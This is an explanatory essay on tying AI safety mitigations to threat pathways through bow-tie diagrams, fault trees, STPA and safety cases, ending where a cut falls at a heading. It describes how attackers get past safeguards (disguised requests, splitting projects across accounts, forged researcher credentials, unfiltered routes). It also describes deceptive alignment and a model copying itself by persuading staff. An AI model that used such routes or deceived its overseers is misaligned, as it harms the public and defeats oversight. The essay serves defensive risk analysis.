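# Linking AI safety mitigations to the threats they are meant to stop

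## What it takes to link a mitigation to a threat

Companies that build advanced AI models take many measures to keep those models from causing serious harm. They train a model to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, check who is asking for access, watch for misuse, and protect the model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) from theft. A measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe is called a mitigation. A mitigation that surrounds a model already in use, such as a filter or an access rule, is also called a safeguard.

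The companies describe their mitigations in public documents, and laws in California and the European Union now refer to some of these documents, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A reader can usually learn from such a document what the company does, but it is harder to learn which harm each measure would prevent, at what point it would do so, and how anyone knows that it works. Linking a mitigation to a threat means answering these three questions for each measure.

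A threat model describes who or what could cause a given harm, by what steps, and what part an AI model plays. One such sequence of steps is a threat pathway. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds that company policies most often cover help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development by automating AI research. Threat modelling came from cybersecurity and national security. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two approaches. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model might help cause it, or they can start from what a model can do and work forward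 to possible harms. Good threat modelling usually does both and produces scenarios detailed enough to name the tasks an attacker must complete and the model abilities that would help.

### The six links

With a threat model in hand, the case for a mitigation is a chain of six links:

1. a named threat;
2. a pathway by which the threat leads to harm;
3. the step on that pathway at which the mitigation acts;
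4. the mitigation, in enough detail that someone could check it is in place;
5. evidence that it works at that step, against the people or systems the threat model describes;
6. the residual risk, meaning whatever remains once the mitigations are taken into account, compared with a stated risk tolerance, the most risk the company will accept.

These are ordinary parts of risk management. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) combines most of them into one process for AI companies, drawing on aviation and nuclear power.

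A pharmacy that stocks a strong opioid is an everyday example. The threat is that people with no medical need get the drug and someone dies of an overdose. On one pathway, a dealer uses a forged prescription to get pills at the counter, then sells them. The pharmacist's rule is to phone the prescribing doctor before handing over the pills, so it acts at the counter. To test the rule, the owner sends in testers with forged prescriptions and counts how many get pills. If dealers try forty times a year, for one pack each time, and the phone call stops nine in ten attempts, four packs get out. The owner tolerates five a year, so the rule looks sufficient. But if employees also steal ten packs a year from the stockroom, the total is fourteen, and even a perfect phone check would only reduce it to ten. The testers' results would not show that the pharmacy also needs a locked cabinet and a stock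 count, because they only cover the counter.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. If attackers try pathway *i* a total of *n*ᵢ times a year, and its steps succeed with probabilities *p*ᵢ₁, *p*ᵢ₂ and so on (each one assuming that the steps before it succeeded), then the expected number of harms a year is

Σᵢ *n*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ₁ × *p*ᵢ₂ × …

A mitigation typically lowers one factor in one of these products and leaves the other pathways unchanged. Sometimes it makes another pathway more likely, since a dealer who fails at the counter may try bribing a clerk.

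One AI example is a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that screens conversations with a model and blocks weapons-related answers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs "classifier guards" with the threat of a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. On the most direct pathway, such a person asks the model for help through the ordinary product, receives it and acts on it. The classifier is meant to block the answer before it reaches the user. Anthropic says it judges how serious a threat jailbreaks are (inputs that get a model or its filters to let through what they should stop) through attacks by its own testers, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and intelligence on real attackers. Complete evidence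 would also cover uplift, which is how much more an attacker who gets past the classifier can achieve than the same person without the model.

Two other pathways avoid the classifier. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without it, and Anthropic lists security controls against theft. Anthropic also exempts some trusted users from the classifier, so the access check is the relevant mitigation against anyone who obtains that status by deceit. The least precise step is the comparison with a tolerance. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry provide a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The policy doesn't quantify "significantly" there, so careful readers could disagree about whether the same test results show that the company has met the standard.

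### How a link fails

A filter that stops a would-be poisoner also stops some toxicologists, and monitoring takes staff and computing power, so sooner or later a company will want to drop or loosen a measure. If nobody has recorded which threat the measure was meant to stop, nobody can tell whether the change is safe. Two filters at the same step might be redundant, or one might catch what the other misses. A measure that looks minor might be the only one blocking some pathway to harm. A list of measures without their purposes also doesn't show which threats have no measure against them.

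Outsiders have less information than the company. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' revisions made their commitments weaker or less specific, and they point out that without a log of changes and reasons, an observer cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from a lowering of standards. Campos and colleagues similarly object that a company that never states its risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of mitigations, and most third parties cannot tell what it is.

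The chain can break in at least five ways.

- A mitigation has no threat. The company lists a measure and never says which harm it would prevent, so there is nothing to test it against.
- A threat has no mitigation. This is hard to spot from inside, which is why *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers map the pathways themselves and compare their map with the developer's. The developer's argument in that case (a safety case, in the trade's term) rested on the theory that an AI must have both stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. A credible pathway that needs neither would weaken the whole argument. Among the pathways the reviewers considered is one in which staff come to rely on AI so heavily that safety systems decay, and a later model exploits the weakness.
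- A mitigation acts at the wrong step. Identity checks at sign-up do nothing about an attacker who takes over an existing customer's account.
- There is no evidence. The company describes the measure and perhaps its good intentions, and stops there.
- The evidence is about something else. A filter that stops blunt questions from casual users may fail against a patient expert, and a test on last year's model may not hold for this year's. Threats move as well: the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls for regular updates to threat models as new kinds of attack appear and the balance between attackers and defenders shifts.

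It is fair to object that requiring a named threat for every mitigation is too strict, because AI is a general-purpose technology and companies have to prepare for dangers that nobody has yet described. A channel for employees to report worries, or open-ended testing that looks for surprises, serves no single pathway, so a strict company would discard both. I think most risk managers would agree that such measures should be labelled as ways to discover threats. A company can judge them by whether they find any, but it should not count them as protection against a particular weapon or attack.

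### Pairing a measure of risk with a measure of control

Campos and colleagues try to make the last two links, evidence and tolerance, measurable by using two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how high a risk is. It is most often a model's score on a test of some dangerous ability, but it can also come from outside the company, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well a mitigation works, such as how easily testers can jailbreak the model or how many jailbroken conversations occur each month. The indicators' thresholds are set in pairs, so that if a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the matching control indicator must reach its own. If the company cannot meet the control threshold, development stops until it can.

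Once a company has fixed any two of the risk tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold, the third follows. In principle, a company could choose how capable a model to build and then work out how strong its controls must be. Campos and colleagues think the order is reversed in practice. Since few mitigations exist for the most serious risks, they see the controls as more or less fixed and the model's capability as the thing a company can really vary.

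In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The company must then maintain "security level 3", a grade of protection against theft of the weights, to keep the chance of roughly $500 million in economic damage under 1% a year. Checked against the six links, the example is incomplete. Protection against theft doesn't stop a paying customer from using the model for hacking through the ordinary service, so the 1% could hold only if something else covered that pathway. The wider scheme provides for this with separate control indicators for containment (who can get at the model) and deployment (what people can do with it). It also has a category for assurance processes, which would give positive evidence that a dangerously capable model will not do harm. Campos and colleagues report that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an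 assurance process that gave strong guarantees for language models.

The weak point of this approach is its numbers. Campos and colleagues suggest asking expert panels, for instance, which hacking task a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. A test built from such tasks would tie a model's score to real-world risk. But they concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of control keeps risk under the tolerance. Aviation engineers, whose American regulator sets a limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, can draw on long records of how parts fail. AI has no such record, and the Frontier Model Forum describes most estimates of its risks as qualitative, with the few numbers often coming from expert judgement. A figure like 1% a year could therefore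 give a false impression of precision. Pairing a capability with the mitigation it requires is still useful without the figure, because someone can check a commitment such as "if the model can do this, the filter must withstand that".

A risk tolerance also needs a baseline. Some companies use a fixed date and measure how much more dangerous the world is than it was with the tools available in 2023. Others measure only the risk their model adds to what is already available, including rivals' models. The second approach allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each release adds too little risk to matter on its own but the total keeps rising.

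### The documents that list mitigations

Most of the evidence about how companies link mitigations to threats comes from a few kinds of document. The central one is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. A framework typically sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger mitigations. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed later that year, but most came after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), a press release from the summit's opening day, lists sixteen companies that accepted the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish frameworks. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined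 in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a frontier safety framework. According to the index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six had not, while IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on devices.

The text they signed, reproduced in the AGORA policy database as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers both ends of the chain well but leaves out the middle. Companies must assess risks, including how well their mitigations work. They must set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how mitigations will keep risk within them, and go ahead only if they judge that the residual risk stays below them. If no mitigation can achieve that, they promise not to develop or deploy the model. But no clause requires a company to set out a pathway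 or say at which step a mitigation acts, so a company could comply with the wording by providing a list of dangers, a list of measures and a threshold.

A model card, or system card, is the document a developer publishes with a particular model to report its properties, tests and safeguards. According to Stelling and colleagues, a framework is a formal commitment to ongoing practices, while a card may record only what the company did at one point in time. Cards also vary in depth, even between models from the same company. They are still the more natural place to look for evidence that a safeguard works, because a framework is often written before the model it will apply to.

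Risk reports are newer, and Anthropic has required itself to produce them since February 2026. It defines them as accounts of how capabilities, threat models and active mitigations "fit together", with an assessment of the overall level of risk. They come closer to covering the six links than any other kind of company document. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself, which makes outside review important.

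The most general documents are statements of principle, in which a company names values it intends to uphold, such as safety or fairness. Researchers also compile catalogues of mitigations from many sources. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorts measures by kind, with security and content controls under one heading and access management and staged release under another. Some entries give a broad purpose, such as preventing theft or misuse, but a company must still work out who might carry out the theft or misuse and which route the measure blocks.

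## Bow-tie analysis and related ways to map threats and barriers

A bow-tie diagram shows threat pathways as lines that run from left to right through a single unwanted event. Possible causes fan out on the left and possible consequences on the right, which gives the diagram its shape. Analysts mark each mitigation, called a barrier, on the line it should interrupt. This fills in the middle of the chain, which the Seoul commitments leave out.

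### How to draw one

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommends the method to AI developers and gives a small example. Suppose a company limits how many requests each customer can send to its model. The analysts first choose the central event, here users getting around the limit. Then they list causes: people open several accounts, steal other customers' access keys, or use one key on many devices. They place preventive barriers, such as stronger login checks and a cap on devices per key, between the causes and the event.

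On the right side of the bow-tie, one consequence is that somebody collects enough of the model's answers to train another model on them. Reactive barriers limit the damage after the event, and here they include automatic alerts for unusual use, human review and account suspension.

Last, the analysts identify the conditions that would defeat each barrier, which risk managers call escalation factors. A device cap, for example, does little if the company identifies devices by something a user can easily fake. Each escalation factor may need its own control, and the most detailed diagrams also list the maintenance, training and audits that keep the barriers working.

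Choosing the central event takes some judgement. A useful one is usually the moment when the company loses control of the situation, before the worst harm has happened. An event as late as "many people die" leaves almost nothing for the right side of the diagram, and one as early as "a user types a harmful question" leaves the left side nearly empty.

The chemical industry has strict criteria for what may appear as a barrier on the main lines of a bow-tie diagram. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) defines a barrier as a measure, or group of measures, that can by itself stop a threat from becoming the central event or reduce the consequences afterwards. It must also be effective, independent and auditable. According to *More Effective Bow Ties and Better Siting and Layout of Facilities* (2017), *effective* means able to stop the threat completely, and *independent* means independent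 of both the threat and the other barriers. *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method* explains that lesser controls are kept off the main lines because a diagram crowded with them may make staff think that the event can never happen.

By this standard, a clause in the terms of service that forbids weapons work is not a barrier, because it relies on the attacker to obey it. An alert alone isn't one either, but an alert combined with a reviewer on duty and the power to close the account could be. Hardly any AI filter stops a threat completely, so a bow-tie for AI has to relax the requirement that barriers do so and record how often each one fails.

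### Fault trees and event trees

Bow-tie analysis was developed at ICI, a British chemical company, while it was learning from the 1974 Flixborough explosion, which killed 28 people at another firm's plant. IChemE's *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, a history of process safety in Australia, reports that David Gill of ICI was presenting the bow-tie on a company course by 1975. Gill's paper was part of the 1979 course notes. Staff at the University of Queensland received those notes only in 2007, so the common account that ICI presented them there in 1979 seems to be mistaken. Pilkington writes in *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* that bow-ties were not widely used before the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988. Shell then funded research on them and became the first major company to adopt them.

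A bow-tie joins two older diagrams at the event they share. The left half comes from the fault tree, which works backwards from an event to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Its branches meet at AND gates, where every failure must occur, or OR gates, where one is enough. Suppose an attacker gets dangerous help if the model complies AND a filter misses the answer, OR if the attacker has an account the filter doesn't cover. If these three conditions are independent and have made-up probabilities of 10%, 10% and 2%, the AND gate gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and the OR gate gives 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 3%.

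Engineers also look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the event. In this example, one minimal cut set is the model's compliance together with the filter's miss, and the other is the exempt account alone. A cut set with a single member deserves attention first, because that one failure can cause the event by itself.

The right half comes from the event tree, which works forwards through yes-or-no questions, such as whether monitoring notices the conversation and, if not, whether the attacker can carry out the practical work. If monitoring misses half the conversations and the attacker can do the practical work in a fifth of those cases (again, invented figures), then 3% × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3% of attempts end in an attack. A typical bow-tie omits the fault tree's gates and shows only causes, barriers and consequences on simple lines. People who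 have never seen a fault tree can read it, but it can't easily show that two causes must occur together.

### A bow-tie for a safeguarded model

An example event is "a safeguarded model gives serious help to a would-be attacker", where serious help means an answer that gets the attacker past a step they could not have managed without the model. The left side of the bow-tie might look like this.

| Cause | Preventive barriers | What could defeat them |
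|---|---|---|
| The attacker disguises a harmful request | Training the model to refuse; a classifier that checks requests and answers | One disguise that works on both |
| The attacker splits a project into innocent-looking questions | Monitoring that connects conversations over time | Spreading the questions over several accounts or several companies' models |
| The attacker obtains an exemption meant for trusted researchers | Checks on identity and purpose; closer monitoring of exempt accounts | Forged credentials; takeover of a real researcher's account |
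| The attacker uses a route that the company never connected to the classifier | A complete inventory of routes to the model; a default block on any route without a filter | A new product or partner that staff add in a hurry |

A more accurate classifier would help with disguised requests but would do little about a project split into pieces, because no single piece looks harmful. Monitoring counts as preventive only if it acts before the attacker has the answer. If reviewers read the logs the next morning, it belongs on the right side of the diagram. A later section describes a real case of the unconnected route, involving contractors.

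Theft of the model's weights isn't in the table because the central event, as worded, involves a model that still has its safeguards. The company needs a second diagram for theft.

On the right side of the bow-tie, the attacker may go ahead with the attack, come back for more help, or tell others how to get past the safeguards. Closing the account makes it harder to come back, but the attacker keeps any answer already given. Fixing the weakness quickly limits its spread to other attackers. Most of the remaining barriers against the attack itself belong to other people, such as suppliers who screen buyers of dangerous materials, police, hospitals and network defenders. A company that counts on these barriers should find out whether they exist and who runs them.

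Analysts can write a measured miss rate beside each barrier on the diagram, with the date of the test and the kind of attacker it simulated, because the diagram alone doesn't show whether a barrier works.

### What gets past several barriers

All the figures in this part are invented. Suppose refusal training and a classifier each miss 10% of harmful attempts. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But suppose half of each barrier's misses share a cause, perhaps because engineers trained both on the same examples and the same unusual disguise fools both. Then 5% of attempts beat both barriers through the shared cause, and the remaining 5% of misses on each side coincide only by chance:

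0.05 + 0.05² = 0.0525, or about 5.3%.

So more than five times as many attempts get through, although each barrier performs as well as before when tested alone. A third barrier with the same weakness would only bring the total to 0.05 + 0.05³, still about 5%, whereas a third independent barrier would have cut the original 1% to 0.1%.

Testing the classifier on attempts that have already beaten the refusal training would show directly whether the two barriers fail independently. The classifier would miss 10% of these attempts if the failures were independent and about 52% in the shared-cause case. Testing each barrier separately would not distinguish the two cases.

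Some traffic may never meet the barriers at all. If a share *u* of attempts avoids them, and they miss a share *q* of the rest, then the share that gets through is

*u* + (1 − *u*)*q*.

With *u* = 5% and *q* = 1%, the total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. Perfect barriers would lower it only to 5%. Cutting the uncovered share from 5% to 1%, with the same barriers, would lower it to 2%. With the shared-cause figure for *q*, the total is 10%. A company in this position would gain more from looking for uncovered routes than from improving its classifier.

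It's easy to use the wrong number for *u*, which is a share of attackers' attempts rather than of ordinary traffic. Attackers look for gaps, so a route that carries 1% of ordinary traffic could carry most of the malicious traffic once they learn about it.

Success rates per attempt also understate the chance that a persistent attacker will eventually succeed. At 1% per attempt, someone who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) points out that real attempts are not independent, using the example of phishing. Attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so a calculation that assumes independence underestimates the chance of an eventual breach.

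### Failures that no single barrier causes

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from a different idea about accidents. Parts can fail, but harm can also come from the way working parts interact. Analysts therefore study who or what controls the system, and they go through roughly these steps:

1. They set the system's boundary and list the losses to avoid, along with the dangerous states that could lead to them.
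2. They draw the control structure, which shows each controller (a person, a team or a program), the actions it can take and the feedback it receives.
3. For each action, they ask when it would be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or too long or too short.
4. They look for reasons why a controller might act that way, such as false feedback or a mistaken picture of what is going on.
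5. They write new constraints to prevent it.

Koessler and Schuett illustrate this with aircraft brakes. One unsafe action is the crew failing to brake by hand when the automatic brake provides too little force. A possible cause is a wheel-speed signal that briefly reads zero during anti-skid braking and gives two controllers false information at once. For AI, Touzet and colleagues describe a release process in which a program checks a model's outputs against company policy and a human team can override the program. In their example, the program approves a disguised request for a laboratory procedure, and the human team overrides it too late.

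A bow-tie could miss how barriers weaken each other. In a hypothetical case, scientists complain that a classifier blocks legitimate work. Managers tell the reviewers to clear the backlog, so the reviewers approve most borderline conversations. Engineers then retrain the classifier on those decisions, and within a few months it lets through much of what it used to stop. Everyone has done their job and nothing has broken, and the bow-tie still shows the classifier and the review team as two separate barriers.

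Nancy Leveson of MIT, who helped to develop STPA, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that bow-ties, fault trees and standard probabilistic risk assessment rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete for modern, computer-heavy systems. Koessler and Schuett accept much of this criticism. A bow-tie assumes a linear chain of events and ignores interactions among causes, consequences and controls, so they consider it unsuitable for problems such as competition between AI companies. They add that it often records what people already know without producing new knowledge.

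AI makes the problem worse in one respect. Engineers can divide a power grid into parts with known failure rates, such as generators and circuit breakers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) observes that nobody can divide a modern neural network this way. A capable system may also discover ways to fail that its designers never included in the diagram.

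Defenders of the bow-tie reply that its simplicity is useful. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024) says the method has stayed popular because it works well as a picture and a prompt for discussion, and proposes extending it to nonlinear systems. STPA has drawbacks too. It takes a long time to learn and apply, it has no standardised procedure, and specialists still dispute whether it finds more causes than older methods or just different ones. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to begin with a bow-tie and use STPA on the complicated parts.

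That advice suits misuse, where the main sequence of events is nearly linear: someone asks, the model answers, and the person acts. It works less well when the model is the threat. In another of Koessler and Schuett's examples, a model copies itself during training, and one possible cause is that it persuades staff to give it access. The staff who are supposed to stop the copying would then be part of its cause, which a row of independent barriers cannot represent.

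A detailed bow-tie would also be useful to attackers, since it shows which barriers block which routes and what can defeat each barrier. A company therefore has a reasonable motive not to publish the full diagram, although outsiders then have to take more on trust.

### Developers draw their own

Some people who build AI products have used the method. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams who worked on AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through several steps and use tools such as databases or other software. In an interview of about an hour, each developer used a shared online whiteboard to map one risk that their team had tried to mitigate, placing it in the centre and then adding causes, preventive controls, consequences and protective controls. The researchers coded the transcripts to identify the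 controls developers named and the trouble they had with them.

Developers most often controlled an agent by limiting its agency. Fifteen restricted how freely it could adapt, for instance with a fixed workflow or a limited answer format. Eight limited its tools or how it could use them, seven required a person to approve or revise its actions, and five gave it easier goals. Other controls left the agent more freedom. Fourteen developers checked its work, often with a second AI model, 11 filtered the data going in or out, and nine controlled which data and tools it could reach. One agent could use a sales database and Google Search, but never together, so that confidential figures would not leak into a search.

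Ten developers struggled to assess the risks, often because they lacked a reliable standard for correct answers or enough realistic examples to test on. Without such tests, a developer cannot tell how often a barrier drawn on the diagram fails. Thirteen said that mature controls did not exist yet. One developer, whose team relied on a disclaimer about possible errors, called the disclaimer "a crappy solution".

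Seventeen participants worried that the controls were inconsistent, since many ran on language models too. One described a checking model as "another point of failure". This is the shared-cause problem, because an agent and its checker may misread the same input in the same way, especially if both run on similar models. The study doesn't measure how often this happens.

Fifteen developers also described limited responsibility for risks in parts that other teams had built, or that they saw as outside their job. In one case, an agent depended on another team's tool that had a known vulnerability. That team did not consider the vulnerability a priority, so the developer's team had to find a workaround. A bow-tie with a named owner for each barrier would at least make such a gap visible.

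Lee and colleagues used bow-ties to structure interviews but did not test whether drawing them makes a product safer. They selected people at a single company who had already worked on risks, so their sample may be more aware of risk than most developers. Because each developer started from a risk their team had tried to mitigate, the exercise could not reveal threats that nobody had addressed. In the wider interviews, developers prioritized risks that threatened the product's performance, adoption or legal compliance, and paid less attention to distant social harms.

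### Putting probabilities on the boxes

A preprint posted in June 2026 assigns numbers to every part of a bow-tie. The central event is humans losing control of advanced AI by 2070. The left side has six threats, each with two or three preventive barriers, and the right side has six consequences. Each threat has a starting probability, and each barrier has a probability of failing when needed. These estimates are ranges around a most likely value and are based on expert surveys and writings about AI risk.

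One threat is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Its starting probability is 20%, and its three barriers fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time. Multiplying these gives 2.7%, and the probabilities for all six pathways add up to about 12.4%. The preprint then uses Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the sum 1,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. The median was 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

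That narrow interval is a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is. The simulation draws each input separately, so guesses that are too high tend to cancel guesses that are too low, but experts who are wrong about AI may well all be wrong in the same direction. In the preprint, moving all six starting probabilities together from the bottom of their ranges to the top raises the result from 8.2% to 17.9%.

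The simulation also assumes that barriers fail independently. If the barriers on each line instead failed together as often as their individual rates allow, the same central inputs would give about 38%. The simulation treats the threats as mutually exclusive, so their probabilities cannot total more than 100%, yet the upper ends of their ranges add up to 128%.

Many inputs have little support. The 60% failure rate for a barrier that confines the AI draws on an online discussion of role-playing experiments in which one person, playing an AI, tries to talk another into letting it out. According to the appendix, no source states the range directly, and many other entries have similar notes. The preprint cites agreement with expert surveys as support for its result, but some of its inputs came from the same surveys.

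The preprint's severity figure for the right side of the bow-tie is a mistake. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10 if control is lost, and suggests that barriers would keep the average outcome low to moderate. But its formula has already multiplied by the chance of losing control. Without that factor, the published inputs give about 14, which is off the ten-point scale because the formula adds up six consequences. The 1.85 therefore can't show that a loss of control would be mild.

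Comparisons within such a model are safer to rely on than its overall estimate because they show which assumptions matter. Here, the threats' starting probabilities affect that estimate more than any group of barriers the preprint tests. But the comparisons also depend on which barriers the diagram includes. Malicious misuse has the lowest starting probability of the six threats but contributes the second-most to the overall estimate, partly because it has two barriers and the others have three. Adding a third barrier with a 50% failure rate would halve its contribution.

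*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for advanced AI as at an early stage compared with other safety-critical fields. Where data are scarce, Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, to precise probabilities. On that approach, the loss-of-control bow-tie might support an estimate of "somewhere between a few per cent and several tens of per cent, if these pathways and inputs are right", which is vague but better reflects the uncertainty in the inputs.

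Touzet and colleagues see more value in numerical estimates, if analysts train experts to judge their own confidence, collect the estimates through a formal procedure and update them as evidence arrives. They suggest handling shared failures with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of one event depends on whether others have happened. Such a network could use the classifier's miss rate on attempts that had already got past the refusal training.

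Experts can also answer narrower questions. Touzet and colleagues describe an exercise by Murray, one of their co-authors, in which cybersecurity specialists looked at hacking tasks that a language model could solve and estimated an attacker's chance of completing one step with the model's help. An estimate for one step is easier to check against later tests and incidents than an estimate of what will happen to humanity by 2070. Touzet and colleagues would accept such estimates as evidence in a safety case, where a company has to argue that its system is safe enough.

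## Safety cases as arguments from threat to evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A bow-tie diagram shows where a company has put its barriers, and a safety case must convince a sceptical reader that those barriers are good enough or that the system needs none. Many AI authors take their definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, quotes it.

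The developer carries the burden of proof, so readers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, in which the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Test reports become a safety case only when someone explains why they are enough to show that the system is safe.

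### From reactors to language models

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety traditionally meant following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not make companies work out how their own systems might fail. A safety case requires them to do this, and nuclear, petrochemical and rail regulators came to require one before granting a licence. The Ministry of Defence asks for one with all the equipment it buys. Aerospace firms and makers of self-driving cars also write safety cases.

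There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but that critics complain of false assurance because an adequate case is hard to write and review.

Safety cases are attractive for AI because a regulator can ask a developer to argue that a new model is safe, even if the regulator can't say which tests or filters would make it safe. But outsiders find it harder to check the regulator, because a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, whereas a rule is usually public and short.

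A safety case also differs from a company's frontier safety framework, which applies to all its most capable models. A safety case covers one system and must do more than show that the company followed its framework. If the framework treats models below some capability threshold as safe to release, the safety case must explain why such models are safe to release.

### The parts of a case

Every safety case has a top claim, such as "this model does not pose unacceptable risk". In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million a year. The context (or scope) states the conditions under which the claim holds, including who can use the model, with which safeguards, and for how long. The sketch covers a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, after which the developer has to write a new case.

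A safety case divides its top claim into increasingly specific sub-claims until they are narrow enough for evidence to support them directly. Two notations are common. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses the three elements in its name. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the corresponding elements are goals, strategies and solutions, with additional boxes for context, assumptions and justifications.

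Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, use CAE to argue that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. One branch of their template, shortened and reworded, goes like this:

- Claim: releasing this model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Argument: divide attacks into known kinds and new kinds.
  - Claim: the model creates no unacceptable risk from known kinds of attack.
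    - Argument: go through the easiest ways in which the model could help an attacker. *Side-claim: the developer has chosen the right ones.*
    - Claim: the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
      - Argument: use test tasks in place of real attacks. *Side-claim: the tasks and the pass mark reflect real conditions.*
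      - Claim: the model does not reach apprentice level on the tasks.
        - Argument: rely on the result of one test set-up. *Side-claim: the testers got the best out of the model.*
        - Evidence: the scores, and an independent review of them.
        - Defeater: the testers may have picked tasks that the model does badly.

The branch uses two kinds of argument. Decomposition breaks a claim into parts, and it fails if a part is missing. Substitution replaces something untestable with something testable, and it fails if the two are not alike enough. The side-claims state these conditions explicitly. A defeater is a specific reason why the evidence might not support the claim, and a good case lists and answers its defeaters.

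Most of the doubt is in the side-claims, which a typical model card leaves out. A reader who sees only the claims and the evidence might therefore think that a low score had settled the matter.

### Four kinds of argument and the mitigations behind them

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four types, which Buhl and colleagues adopt. Each type relies on different mitigations.

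In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. The template above is an inability argument. Filters, account checks and protection of the weights don't support this claim, because it is supposed to be true without them. Mitigations could help only by reducing the ability itself, for instance by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. The developer also has to keep testing, because later updates and better tools can make the same model more capable.

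If the model does have a dangerous ability, the developer can argue from control, meaning that measures around the model, such as classifiers, monitoring, isolation and access restrictions, prevent the harm. A red team (people hired to attack the system) looks for the best way to defeat these measures, and the developer tries to show that even the best attack fails. This argument applies only where the measures operate, so it does not cover stolen weights or any route to the model that lacks the classifiers.

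In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could do harm but reliably won't because of its training. Refusal training fits best here because it changes the model's behavior rather than its surroundings. Good test results may not carry over to real use, since millions of users may together try harder than the testers did to elicit harmful behavior, and some may enter rare inputs that the tests missed. A capable model might also behave well only until it has a chance to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues expect that ruling this out will take fundamental advances in research.

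The fourth type is deference, in which people rely on AI advisers' judgment that another system is safe. The developer would first need a trustworthiness argument for the advisers. If the advisers and the system they judge were trained in similar ways, they could share a flaw, as an agent and its checker might.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from inability arguments to control arguments, and then to trustworthiness and deference arguments, as models grow more powerful. Google DeepMind's plan for misuse uses an inability argument while the model lacks the dangerous ability and a control argument afterwards. A single product can also need several types of argument at once. A chatbot with refusal training and a classifier needs a trustworthiness argument for the training and a control argument for the classifier, unless the developer tests the two together.

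### A template for a model that is too weak to matter

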